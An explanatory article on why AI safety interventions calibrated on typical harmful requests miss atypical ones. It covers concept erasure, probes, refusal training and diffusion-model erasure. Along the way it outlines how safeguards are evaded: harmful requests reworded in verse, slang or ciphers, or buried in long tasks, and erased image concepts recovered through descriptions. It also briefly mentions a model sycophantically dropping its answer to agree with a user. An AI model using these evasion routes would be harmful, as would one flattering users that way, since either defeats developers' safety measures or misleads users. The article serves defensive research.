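# Atypical instances of a harmful concept that survive interventions calibrated on typical ones

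## What makes an instance of a harmful concept typical or atypical?

AI developers often want to stop a model from producing or discussing something harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. They can edit the concept out of the model, alter the model's internal computations while it runs, or train the model to refuse. They fit each of these changes to a sample of examples, and the examples that come to mind first are mostly typical and plainly worded. Researchers working on image generators and language models have tested whether the changes also suppress atypical examples. Understanding their experiments requires knowing what makes an example atypical, a question psychologists studied long before these models existed.

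Take a harmless case. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, applied six published erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from written prompts. After they had erased "vehicle", the edited models still drew bicycles on request. (They could still draw cars as well, so oddness cannot be the whole explanation.)

Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse requests for help building weapons, using examples that name a well-known weapon and ask outright how to make it. A user might instead ask about an obscure device, write the question as dialogue for a play, or place it among maintenance notes in a long spreadsheet. These requests are as harmful as the direct ones, but the training examples include nothing like them.

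A typical instance of a concept closely resembles most other members and few non-members. An atypical instance clearly belongs to the concept but resembles few of its other members.

### Better and worse examples

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of everyday categories better examples than others. An older tradition in philosophy and psychology had treated a category as a list of conditions, with everything that met them counting equally as a member. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), Rosch gave 209 students lists of members of ten categories, including vehicles and weapons, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how well each member fitted their idea of the category. When she split the students at random into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at 0.97 or higher, where 1 is perfect agreement.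 Earlier experiments had shown that such ratings predict how quickly people confirm sentences such as "a robin is a bird".

*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) tries to explain typicality ratings. It builds on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that the things we call by one word need not all share a feature. They may be linked like relatives in a family, where the first shares one feature with the second, and the second shares a different feature with the third. Rosch and Mervis hypothesized that the best examples of a category are the members with the most such links.

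To test this, they took 20 items from each of six categories and had 400 students list the attributes of six items each, with a minute and a half per item. Each attribute was worth one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's score was the total for its attributes. The ranking by this score nearly matched the ranking by typicality, with a correlation of 0.92 for vehicles, 0.94 for weapons and at least 0.84 in every category. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had 2. For weapons the counts were 9 and 0. The most typical weapons included gun, knife and sword, and the least typical included scissors, words, foot and screwdriver.

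Correlations in natural categories don't show what causes what, so Rosch and Mervis also built artificial categories of letter strings, in which they could control how many letters the strings shared. Thirty students learned to sort the strings. In one of the designs, they recognised the strings that shared the most letters with their own category in 560 milliseconds on average, those in between in 617 and those that shared the fewest in 692. They also made about twice as many errors learning the last group as the first. When every string overlapped equally with the rest, these differences disappeared. A further experiment varied how many letters a string shared with the *rival* category. The more it shared, the harder it was to learn, the slower students were to recognise it and the less typical they judged it, so typicality depends on dissimilarity to non-members as well as similarity to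 members.

### Putting a number on typicality

Both ingredients go into a ratio that the computer scientist Zhang proposed in 1992 and that van den Bosch and Daelemans, in *Do Not Forget*, used to find exceptional items in a data set:

typicality of x = (average similarity of x to members) ÷ (average similarity of x to non-members)

If an instance has an average similarity of 0.6 to members of the concept and 0.3 to non-members, its typicality is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, and it counts as typical. If those similarities are 0.2 and 0.4, its typicality is 0.5, and it counts as atypical. An instance with a typicality around 1 is neither typical nor atypical.

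Van den Bosch and Daelemans studied English pronunciation, using seven-letter windows as instances and grouping them by the sound and stress of the middle letter. They defined similarity as one minus distance, and distance as the square root of the share of positions at which two windows differ. Two windows that differ at four of the seven positions are therefore √(4/7) ≈ 0.76 apart and have a similarity of 0.24. In their examples, "ureaucr" (as in "bureaucrat") has a typicality score of 0.428, and a window from a hyphenated word ending in "-iron" has a score of 12.882. Many of the atypical windows came from loanwords with foreign spellings.

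The ratio has two weaknesses for safety work. An instance with a similarity of 0.1 to members and 0.05 to non-members also scores 2, although it resembles hardly anything in the data. A harmful request in a home-made cipher might look like that, so it helps to report the average similarity to members alongside the ratio. Averages also hide small clusters. Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel, in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, attribute part of their results to the fact that exceptions in language data tend to occur in "pockets", small groups whose members resemble one another. An instance in a pocket can have a low average similarity to its category but closely resemble a few other members.

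The choice of similarity measure can also change whether an instance counts as typical. Daelemans and his co-authors describe two options for their kind of data: count all matching features equally, or give more weight to the features that best predict the category. In an invented example with two features, purpose and style, the instance is a request for weapon instructions in verse. All members of the concept share its purpose and a tenth of them are in verse, while no non-members share its purpose but half of them are in verse. With equal weights, the request's average similarity is 0.55 to members and 0.25 to non-members, a ratio of 2.2. With nine-tenths of the weight on style, the averages become 0.19 and 0.45, and the ratio drops to 0.42. A person who reads for purpose will therefore find the request typical, even though it is atypical under the weights of a classifier that relies mostly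 on style.

### Rare members, odd wording, odd settings

An instance can be atypical in its kind, its form, or its context. A blimp is a rare kind of vehicle, and a request about a little-known poison is a rare kind of dangerous request. A common kind can also appear in an unusual form, such as a car in a child's crayon drawing, or a question about a well-known poison written in slang, in verse, or in a language that few of the model's users write. Or an instance can be ordinary in kind and form but appear in an unusual context, such as a car on the seabed, or a plainly worded harmful question halfway through a long programming task.

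Rosch's experiments concern only rare members. Extending the idea to wording and setting relies on the ratio, which falls whenever an instance differs from other members in any feature that the similarity measure counts. The extension seems reasonable, but the sources of atypicality are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, adding twenty obscure poisons to the training examples, all in the same plain English, would not obviously help with slang. Real cases often combine these sources.

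Researchers call rare requests the input tail. Language models also have an output tail of rare answers, because they normally choose each word partly at random and can answer the same request in many ways. A model might refuse a blunt, typical request 999 times in 1,000 and comply once. That one answer is rare even though the request is typical. A tester who sends 10,000 unusual requests once each learns about the input tail but misses most of the output tail, while one who sends a single ordinary request 10,000 times learns about the output tail but misses the input tail.

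### Atypical instances and borderline cases

People agree that an ostrich is a bird, though a poor example of one, so it is an atypical instance. A carpet is a borderline case of furniture because people disagree about whether it counts.

*Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) tested how consistently people judge category membership. Thirty students judged the same 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two sessions, and a separate group rated the pairs for typicality. The students agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers about highly typical members and about unrelated things, such as cucumber and furniture. They disagreed with one another, and often with themselves, about pairs of intermediate typicality, such as bookends and furniture. According to the essay *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, people changed their minds on 22 percent of the intermediate items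 and under 3 percent of the clear ones.

Items whose membership in a category is doubtful also tend to be atypical of it, and theorists disagree about how closely membership and typicality are related. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (2007) defends the view that similarity to a prototype, the best example of a category, can explain both, against philosophers and linguists who hold that they are separate notions. Typicality can vary even when membership is certain. For example, people rate some even numbers as better examples of even numbers than others, though all of them are clearly even.

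Tests of a safety measure need to distinguish atypical instances of a harmful concept from borderline ones, whichever theory of concepts is correct. If a model explains how a historical poison worked, reasonable judges may disagree about whether anything went wrong. If it gives usable instructions for making the poison because the request was in verse, they will agree that something did. A low typicality score cannot separate the two cases, since the ratio takes the membership labels as given. For example, the screwdriver is at the bottom of the weapons list, but it is clearly a weapon in an assault and hardly one in a toolbox. Testers therefore have to ask about membership separately, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did, and set aside the cases on which judges split.

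### Typical for people, typical for a model

A developer who picks "obvious" examples of a harmful concept relies on a human sense of what is obvious. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that models share it. The paper took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychological studies, including those of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg, and compared them with the embeddings of more than 40 language models, which are the lists of numbers the models use to represent words. Clusters of these embeddings matched the human categories well above chance. But for most models, the closeness of an item's embedding to that of its category name ("robin" to "bird", for instance) had a correlation below 0.2 with human ratings of how typical the item is. BERT, an older and much smaller model than most of the others, reached 0.38. The layers that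 separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

These were open models of up to 72 billion parameters and the items were everyday nouns, so the finding may not apply to larger systems or to whole requests. A different kind of test also gave a milder result. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, compared how predictable two sentences like "X is a type of Y" were to a model, one naming a member that people think of readily and the other a member that they seldom name. The models identified the more readily named member more accurately when the gap between the two was wide. For the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose by almost 20 percent from the narrowest gaps to the widest. The models do learn some of what people find typical. But training data has its own frequencies, and web text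 may well mention swords, from games and novels, more often than kitchen knives used in assaults. An example that its author considers typical may therefore be somewhat atypical for the model.

### Four interventions and what it means to calibrate them

An intervention is any change a developer makes to suppress a concept in a model. The calibration set consists of the examples the developer uses to fit the intervention or choose its settings. It takes a different form in each of the four main methods.

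Concept erasure changes a model or its internal representations so that the model can no longer produce a concept, or so that nobody can read the concept from the representations. Saha and colleagues divide all concepts into an erase set (the target and everything that falls under it) and a preserve set (the rest). The developer wants to remove everything in the erase set but usually supplies only a name or a few prompts. For example, a developer who calibrates an erasure on "vehicle" uses that word to work out what to change.

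Unlearning changes a trained language model so that it no longer gives out chosen knowledge, such as how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Typically the developer trains the model further on texts that contain this knowledge, using an objective that pushes the model away from them, and on other texts to preserve the rest of its knowledge. The calibration set is both sets of texts, in whatever languages and formats they are in.

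Steering is meant to strengthen or weaken a behaviour without changing the model's weights. At one layer, the developer adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's activation, which is the list of numbers the model computes from its input at that layer. The steering vector is often a difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. The calibration examples are those the developer uses to compute the two averages and any used to choose the layer and the strength.

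Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, either by showing it such requests with refusals or by rewarding it for refusing. Developers normally add harmless requests paired with helpful answers, so the model does not learn to refuse everything. This whole mixture is the calibration set. No one writes down a rule for what to refuse, so the model has to extend the pattern to new requests.

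How far a method can extend such a pattern may depend on what it retains from its examples. Psychologists ask a similar question about people, which *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended* (Lieto, 2019) illustrates with a penguin. Someone who compares the penguin with a prototype of a bird, something like a robin, will find a poor match, while someone who compares it with individual birds they remember will do better if one of those birds was a penguin. Similarly, a developer can include atypical instances in the calibration set, but a method that reduces the set to a single average may retain little information about them.

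## Why would an intervention fitted to typical examples miss atypical ones?

When most examples in a calibration set are typical, their average is too, and an intervention built on that average may hardly affect the atypical ones. Other methods learn to separate harmful examples from harmless ones, and the easiest rule to learn may depend on words and formats that are common in typical harmful examples but missing from atypical ones. The two problems can occur together, because an average over harmful examples includes the wording they share.

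### What an average leaves behind

Suppose a model's activation at some layer consists of only two numbers. Activations on harmless inputs scatter around (0, 0). Of the harmful inputs in the calibration set, 95 percent are typical, with activations scattered around (4, 0), and 5 percent are atypical, with activations scattered around (0, 4). Each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so both harmful groups are centred four standard deviations from the harmless centre and are easy to tell apart from the harmless inputs.

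A developer who wants to erase the concept computes the difference in means. The harmful average is 0.95 × (4, 0) + 0.05 × (0, 4) = (3.8, 0.2). Since the harmless average is (0, 0), the difference is also (3.8, 0.2), which is within about three degrees of the typical group's direction.

The developer then projects this direction out by subtracting from every activation its component along the arrow. The arrow's length is √(3.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 3.805. The typical centre has a component of 4 × 3.8 / 3.805 ≈ 3.99 along the arrow and one of 4 × 0.2 / 3.805 ≈ 0.21 at right angles to it, so only the 0.21 remains. For the atypical centre these two values are swapped, so the projection removes 0.21 and leaves 3.99.

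Each activation is now a single number, its position on the line at right angles to the arrow. Harmless activations centre on 0, typical harmful ones on −0.21 and atypical harmful ones on 3.99. The harmful average is 0.95 × (−0.21) + 0.05 × 3.99 = 0, the same as the harmless average. Yet a cut-off at 2 catches about 98 percent of the atypical instances and wrongly flags about 2 percent of the harmless ones.

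An ordinary test could easily miss this. The AUROC, a common measure of how well a score separates two classes, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a score no better than chance. On test data with the same 95-to-5 mixture, the remaining number has an AUROC of 0.47, so the erasure appears to have worked, but for the atypical instances alone the AUROC is 0.998.

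Adding atypical examples to the calibration set does not solve the problem if the method removes only one direction. If atypical examples make up 20 percent of the harmful examples, the projection leaves the typical group 0.97 from the harmless centre and the atypical group 3.88. With an even split, the removed direction points halfway between the groups, and both end up 2.83 from the harmless centre, on opposite sides of it. To suppress both, the developer has to remove two directions, which requires knowing that there are two groups. Steering vectors computed as a difference in means may have the same weakness.

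### What a proof of erasure covers

The projection in this example meets a formal standard for concept erasure. In *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), activations "linearly guard" a concept if no linear predictor can predict it with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A linear predictor computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant. The condition must hold for every convex loss, including those normally used to train linear classifiers. *LEACE* proves that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when all its classes have the same mean. Here the classes are harmful and harmless, and both have a mean of 0 after the projection.

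For one half of the proof, replacing every example with the mean of its class cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss if the loss is convex. When the class means are equal, this puts every example at the same point, where the predictor can give only one answer, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. For the other half, Belrose and colleagues show that under cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, the class means must be equal if no linear predictor does better than a constant guess.

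Many edits satisfy the theorem, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here x is an activation and E[X] is the average activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the concept's labels. LEACE subtracts the average from the activation, whitens the difference, keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, reverses the whitening, and subtracts the result from the original activation.

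In the two-group example, LEACE would also move every point parallel to the arrow, but by a different amount, because it accounts for how the activations vary. The points would end up on a slanted line instead of one at right angles to the arrow. LEACE would still discard the same direction and leave the same single number for each point, apart from its scale and starting point, so the atypical group would still be 3.99 standard deviations from the harmless one.

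This is consistent with the theorem, which describes whole classes of harmful and harmless examples, in the proportions found in the fitting data. If atypical requests later make up half of all harmful ones, the harmful average after the projection moves from 0 to 1.89, and a linear predictor fitted to the new data will work again. If a user sends only atypical requests, the average moves to 3.99.

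### Leakage within subgroups

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested whether real representations have this problem, using the embeddings that image models compute from pictures. They also proved that when a concept has two classes, LEACE removes at most one direction. If the concept shows up along different directions in two subgroups, LEACE therefore leaves some linear trace of it in at least one of them.

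The main test used CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, and the subgroups were images with and without a collapsed lung. Doctors often insert a tube to treat a collapsed lung, so 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also show a collapsed lung. The other 170 are atypical because they show a tube but no collapsed lung.

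After He and colleagues applied LEACE, a linear probe trained and scored on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. They then trained other classifiers to find the tube in separate images, with each image's collapsed-lung status as an extra input. The better of these classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.771 within the two subgroups, compared with 0.870 before the erasure. In a second test, on 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA collection of celebrity faces, the corresponding averages after erasure were between 0.860 and 0.900 for four image models, and the classifiers kept 91.5 to 97.3 percent of their original advantage over chance.

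Most of this leakage, however, comes from sources other than averaging over subgroups. The best results came largely from small neural networks, which can use nonlinear patterns that LEACE does not protect against in any group. A linear classifier reached only 0.606 within the X-ray subgroups, down from 0.822. Some of what remained was sampling error, because the erasure was fitted to one set of images and tested on another. When He and colleagues excluded this error by fitting LEACE to the same embeddings they attacked, the linear classifier still reached 0.564 in one subgroup and 0.530 in the other. When they erased the tube separately within each subgroup, these figures fell to 0.502 and 0.483.

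Averaging therefore had an effect in real data, but a much smaller one than in the two-group example. This is probably because a chest tube changes the embedding in similar ways whether or not the lung has collapsed, so one direction captures most of the linear signal in both subgroups. The example put its groups at right angles, which is close to the worst case. Chest tubes and facial attributes also aren't harmful concepts, and He and colleagues measured what a classifier could recover from an embedding, not what a model would produce.

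A stronger eraser would not necessarily help. He and colleagues give the example of a one-bit representation that equals 1 when either the concept is present or the example belongs to a certain subgroup, but not both. If the two conditions are independent coin tosses, the bit on its own carries no information about the concept, so even a perfect nonlinear test would not detect it. But anyone who also knows whether the example belongs to the subgroup can always tell whether the concept is present.

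### Shortcuts in the calibration set

Suppose 95 percent of the harmful requests in a calibration set begin with "how to make", and only 1 percent of the harmless ones do. A detector that checks only for this phrase will be right 97 percent of the time on a balanced test set from the same source, but it will miss every harmful request without the phrase. It also counts the phrase's absence as evidence that a request is harmless. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, it gives a request without the phrase a 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or about 5 percent, chance of being harmful, whatever the request asks for.

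Researchers call this shortcut learning. Nothing in the calibration set penalises the shortcut, because the phrase and the harm nearly always occur together there. Any method that compares harmful with harmless examples can be affected, whether it computes a difference in means, fits a probe or trains a model to refuse. (In refusal training, a related idea is mismatched generalisation, where a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training never covered.)

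In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes that detect harmful requests rely on shortcuts. They recorded the activation at the last token, or word fragment, of each request in seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted linear classifiers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98 percent on new requests from the same collections, but they report that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on requests from other collections.

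Accuracy fell by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, but by 56 to 99 points on the harmful requests of HarmBench and AdvBench, because the probes classified most of those requests as harmless. One probe for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 went from 99.4 percent accuracy on its own collections to zero on HarmBench. These are mostly blunt, obviously harmful requests, so they were atypical only relative to the collection the probe was trained on.

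Several controls suggest that shortcuts were the cause. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84 to 100 percent accuracy on the original collections, so their harmful and harmless requests differed plainly in vocabulary. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these requests as harmful, and in the worst case recognised only 8 percent as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the innocent requests so that they no longer followed the original pattern, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent.

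Single words also affected the probes. The prompt set XSTest includes safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and the probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of them. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time on every collection. The models could evidently distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, but the probes had learned an easier distinction.

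A probe's accuracy depends on both how it ranks requests and where it sets the threshold between harmful and harmless. Zero accuracy on HarmBench means that the probe classified every request as harmless. It may still have scored those requests higher than truly harmless ones, in which case lowering the threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, and tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 across four models, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. Vocabulary was largely balanced between the classes, so the probes were detecting something beyond the words.

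The probes' advantage was less secure on prompts from another source, OR-Bench, where they scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. The probes flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions but 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. When Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. So the probes detect partly harm and partly the appearance of harm, and they are most likely to miss atypical instances that don't appear harmful.

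Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fitted harmfulness probes to eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions of those models further trained on harmless data. At the last token of the request, the AUROC never fell below 0.9987, even in a model that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. The signal was weaker just before the answer began, when the probes missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests in the models that had become more compliant.

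This shows that a probe can keep working after large changes to a model, and that a model may comply with a request even when its activations make the harmfulness easy to detect. It is weaker evidence about atypical requests, because the harmful examples came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, which have the differences in style that Wang and colleagues had found. Cao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the comparison using requests matched for length and requests from new sources, but the probes were less accurate on the new sources from the start.

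### Averages of the wrong texts

A developer may also average examples that are about a concept without being instances of it. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) studied this in mathematics, where what counts as an instance is exactly defined. He had a language model write as many as 90 short texts on each of 201 mathematical concepts. For each concept, he took the average activation at the end of its texts and subtracted the average over all concepts.

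The resulting vectors were poor at recognising instances. For example, an abelian group is a collection of elements that can be combined in either order with the same result. The integers under addition form one, but the rearrangements of three objects do not, because the result of combining two rearrangements can depend on their order. Texts about the rearrangements still scored higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers. Across many structures, the vectors separated members from non-members with AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.67, no better than word statistics from the texts.

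The models did represent membership. Gangloff trained a linear probe on true and false statements such as "x is a group" and tested it on structures it had not seen. The probe separated true statements from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. Even a difference in means worked well, at 0.82 to 0.89, when he computed it from activations at the object's name in questions about particular objects. The problem therefore lay in which texts he averaged and where in the text he took the activations. Similarly, a vector built from passages that discuss poisons might capture the topic of poison and miss an indirectly worded request for help with a poisoning.

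### When should suppression carry over?

Suppression should reach an atypical instance when it shares the direction or cue that the intervention has learned. For example, a shortcut based on trigger words will catch an instance that contains them. In the two-group example, let θ be the angle between the fitted direction and the line from the harmless centre to the atypical group. A probe that measures position along the fitted direction detects cos θ times the group's distance from the harmless centre, while an erasure that projects the direction out leaves sin θ times that distance.

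Detection therefore tolerates a larger angle than erasure does. At 26 degrees, the probe keeps 90 percent of the signal, which is usually plenty for detection, but erasure leaves 44 percent of the distance. Finding atypical instances along the fitted direction does not show that removing this direction will suppress them.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, measured how well the angle between directions predicts success. They trained probes to separate true from false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. They also tested deception, including cases where a model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. To compare two probe directions a and b, they used a version of the cosine that gives more weight to dimensions in which the test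 data vary:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Cosine similarity weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, explained 98 percent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of data worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent. Two probe directions can have a low ordinary cosine because they differ in dimensions where the activations hardly vary, and those differences have little effect on the probes' results.

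Probes for any of the five types of truth worked well on the other four, but were close to chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on answers that the model had changed to please the user. A probe trained on all the data worked well on all of it, so there was a general direction that training on the narrower datasets had not found.

Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time, then trained new probes on what was left. Probes for the erased type performed no better than chance, but probes for each other type still worked perfectly on that type. So although the types had enough in common for a probe to transfer between them, each was distinct enough to survive the erasure of another.

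Kinds of harm may be related in a similar way. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and data theft, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In nearly every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the combined squared length of the 55 probe directions. Taken at face value, this result implies that an intervention fitted to one kind of harm should work on all the others.

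These results call for caution because each probe was trained on only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from one general collection of instructions, so the shared direction may partly separate that collection from everything else. Gangloff found that vectors built against a single baseline share a large component of this sort. The "weapon" probe gave some of its highest scores to the words "the" and "Halifax". The probes' average accuracy was 0.90 on test data of the same kind as their training data, but 0.65 on a mixture of HarmBench requests and school mathematics problems. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe, the new one was again highly accurate, so the removed direction did not hold all the information. Removing all 55 directions from the model raised its share of safe responses to a set of harmful prompts only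 from 89 to 91 percent.

The clearest success comes from an intervention on a model's parameters. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers, averaged the estimates over many examples, and set the most important parameters to zero, sparing those that mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed no more than about one parameter in 100,000. In one experiment, they chose the parameters using one category of harm, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as hate speech, excluding requests that belonged to both. Harmful output fell sharply for almost all pairs of categories, including this one.

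Averaging did little damage here because the categories relied on many of the same parameters. The parameters Orgad and colleagues found for malware and for physical harm overlapped substantially, while those for harmful categories had almost no overlap with those for trivia questions. The reduction also held when they forced the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase or disabled its ability to refuse. However, further training on a few harmful examples largely restored the behaviour.

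This sharing may depend on the model's training. Orgad and colleagues could remove harmful output from safety-trained models with little loss of other abilities, but this was much harder in versions from before safety training.

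## Does an image model with an erased concept still draw its unusual forms?

It often does. In tests, many models that had almost stopped drawing an object when prompted with its name still drew it from a description that avoided the name. This happens largely because erasure methods start from the concept's name, and their loss functions constrain the model mainly on prompts that contain it.

### From a prompt to a picture

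A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts with pure random noise and cleans it up over some 50 steps. At each step t, a neural network predicts the noise in the current image, x_t, and the program removes part of it. To follow a prompt c, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(x_t, t) + α[ε(x_t, c, t) − ε(x_t, t)]

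The term in brackets is what the prompt adds to the prediction. Because α is greater than 1, a prompt for a car, for example, moves the image further towards a car than the prompted prediction alone would.

The prompt reaches the network through its cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into an embedding. The matrices W_k and W_v then convert the embedding into a key and a value. Each location in the image produces a query, and the better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the location takes in. A patch where a wheel is forming might take in mostly the value for "car".

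Layers other than cross-attention also help to form the object. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares how a model drew two similar cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car's features only when the word was in the prompt, while self-attention, which passes information between parts of the image, contributed in both cases.

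### Where the name enters the loss

Gandikota and colleagues built their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), on this arithmetic. They freeze a copy of the original network, with weights θ*, and train another copy, with weights θ, to reverse the effect of the concept's name. Written out as a loss, as in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a paper on erasure in newer models, the training minimises the average of

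‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − (ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η[ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)])‖²

Here c is the text of the target concept and η sets the strength. Suppose that for one number in the prediction, the original network gives 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "car". With η = 1, the edited network's training target for "car" is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, which is further from the original "car" prediction than the unprompted one is. A related method, Concept Ablation, instead trains the prediction for the target concept to match the one for a neutral anchor, such as "animal" for "cat".

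The erasure is calibrated on the name c. The loss corrects the network on this prompt, and each training image x_t is a partly finished picture that the model draws from it. These pictures are probably typical of the concept. No term in the loss covers a prompt that describes a car without using the word "car".

Erasure can still carry over to prompts that don't name the concept, depending on which layers the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it where the prompt named him and left other artists' styles nearly unchanged, while ESD-u also removed parts of it from other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, which can appear in an image even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*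 (2024) also found that training the layers outside cross-attention worked better for nudity.

The second family of methods edits the cross-attention matrices directly. In UCE, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced, a developer lists embeddings to erase (E) and embeddings to preserve (P), and looks for a new matrix W that minimises

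Σ_{i∈E} ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_{j∈P} ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The target v_i* is the original matrix's output for a replacement prompt, such as "art" in place of an artist's name or an empty prompt in place of nudity. A formula gives the best W in under a minute, without training.

The same formula shows how far the edit reaches. Suppose the developer erases one concept with embedding c, and the preserved embeddings spread evenly in all directions, so that the sum of c_j c_jᵀ is λ times the identity matrix. For any other embedding e, the solution then gives

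W e = W_old e + [(c · e) / (λ + ‖c‖²)] (v* − W_old c)

The last bracket is the full correction for the name, and the fraction before it is the share that e receives. If c and e have length 1 and λ is 0.1, the name receives 1/1.1, or 91 percent, of the correction. An embedding whose cosine with the name is 0.3 receives 27 percent, and one at right angles to the name receives none. Real preserve sets are less even and a description has many tokens, but the edit still affects a new wording only as far as its embeddings resemble the name's.

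*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses one way around concept erasure. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the other words in a prompt carry traces of the concept's name. When Lu, Wang and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore first edits the key and value matrices so that the words around "airplane" produce the keys and values they would have produced around a replacement such as "sky".

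It then trains a small addition to the matrices on eight generated images of the target, minimising

Σ_{i∈S} Σ_l ‖A^i_{t,l} ⊙ M‖²

A is a map of how strongly each image location attends to token i at layer l. The mask M marks where the object is, and ⊙ multiplies the two location by location. S is the set of positions of the target phrase in the prompt. If a prompt never uses the phrase, S is empty and this step does not train on that prompt. The first step adjusts only words that accompany the phrase.

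### Synonyms and descriptions

Synonyms are a mild test of how far these edits generalise. Lu, Wang and colleagues erased ten everyday classes, one per model, and asked for "a photo of" each class and of three synonyms. In the unedited model's images, a classifier recognised the class 98.6 percent of the time when the prompt used its name and 83.6 percent when it used a synonym. With MACE, those figures fell to 8.5 and 10.5 percent, so it prevented about 91 percent of appearances by name and 87 percent by synonym. UCE prevented 86 and 72 percent.

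Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, used prompts further from the concept's name. Their benchmark has 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. They used ChatGPT to write synonyms, short descriptions and long descriptions for them. One description of a dog mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail, eager for a game or a walk. They generated 30 images per prompt from models edited with five methods and used classifiers to check for the erased concept.

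The erasing score is the percentage of images without the concept. For objects, MACE scored 98.6 by name, 90.5 by synonym, 76.4 by short description and 70.5 by long description. But the unedited model also fails to draw the object in 5.7 percent of images by name and 23.2 percent by long description, and these failures count towards the score. A fairer measure is the share of the unedited model's successes that erasure prevents:

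prevented = (edited score − unedited score) / (100 − unedited score)
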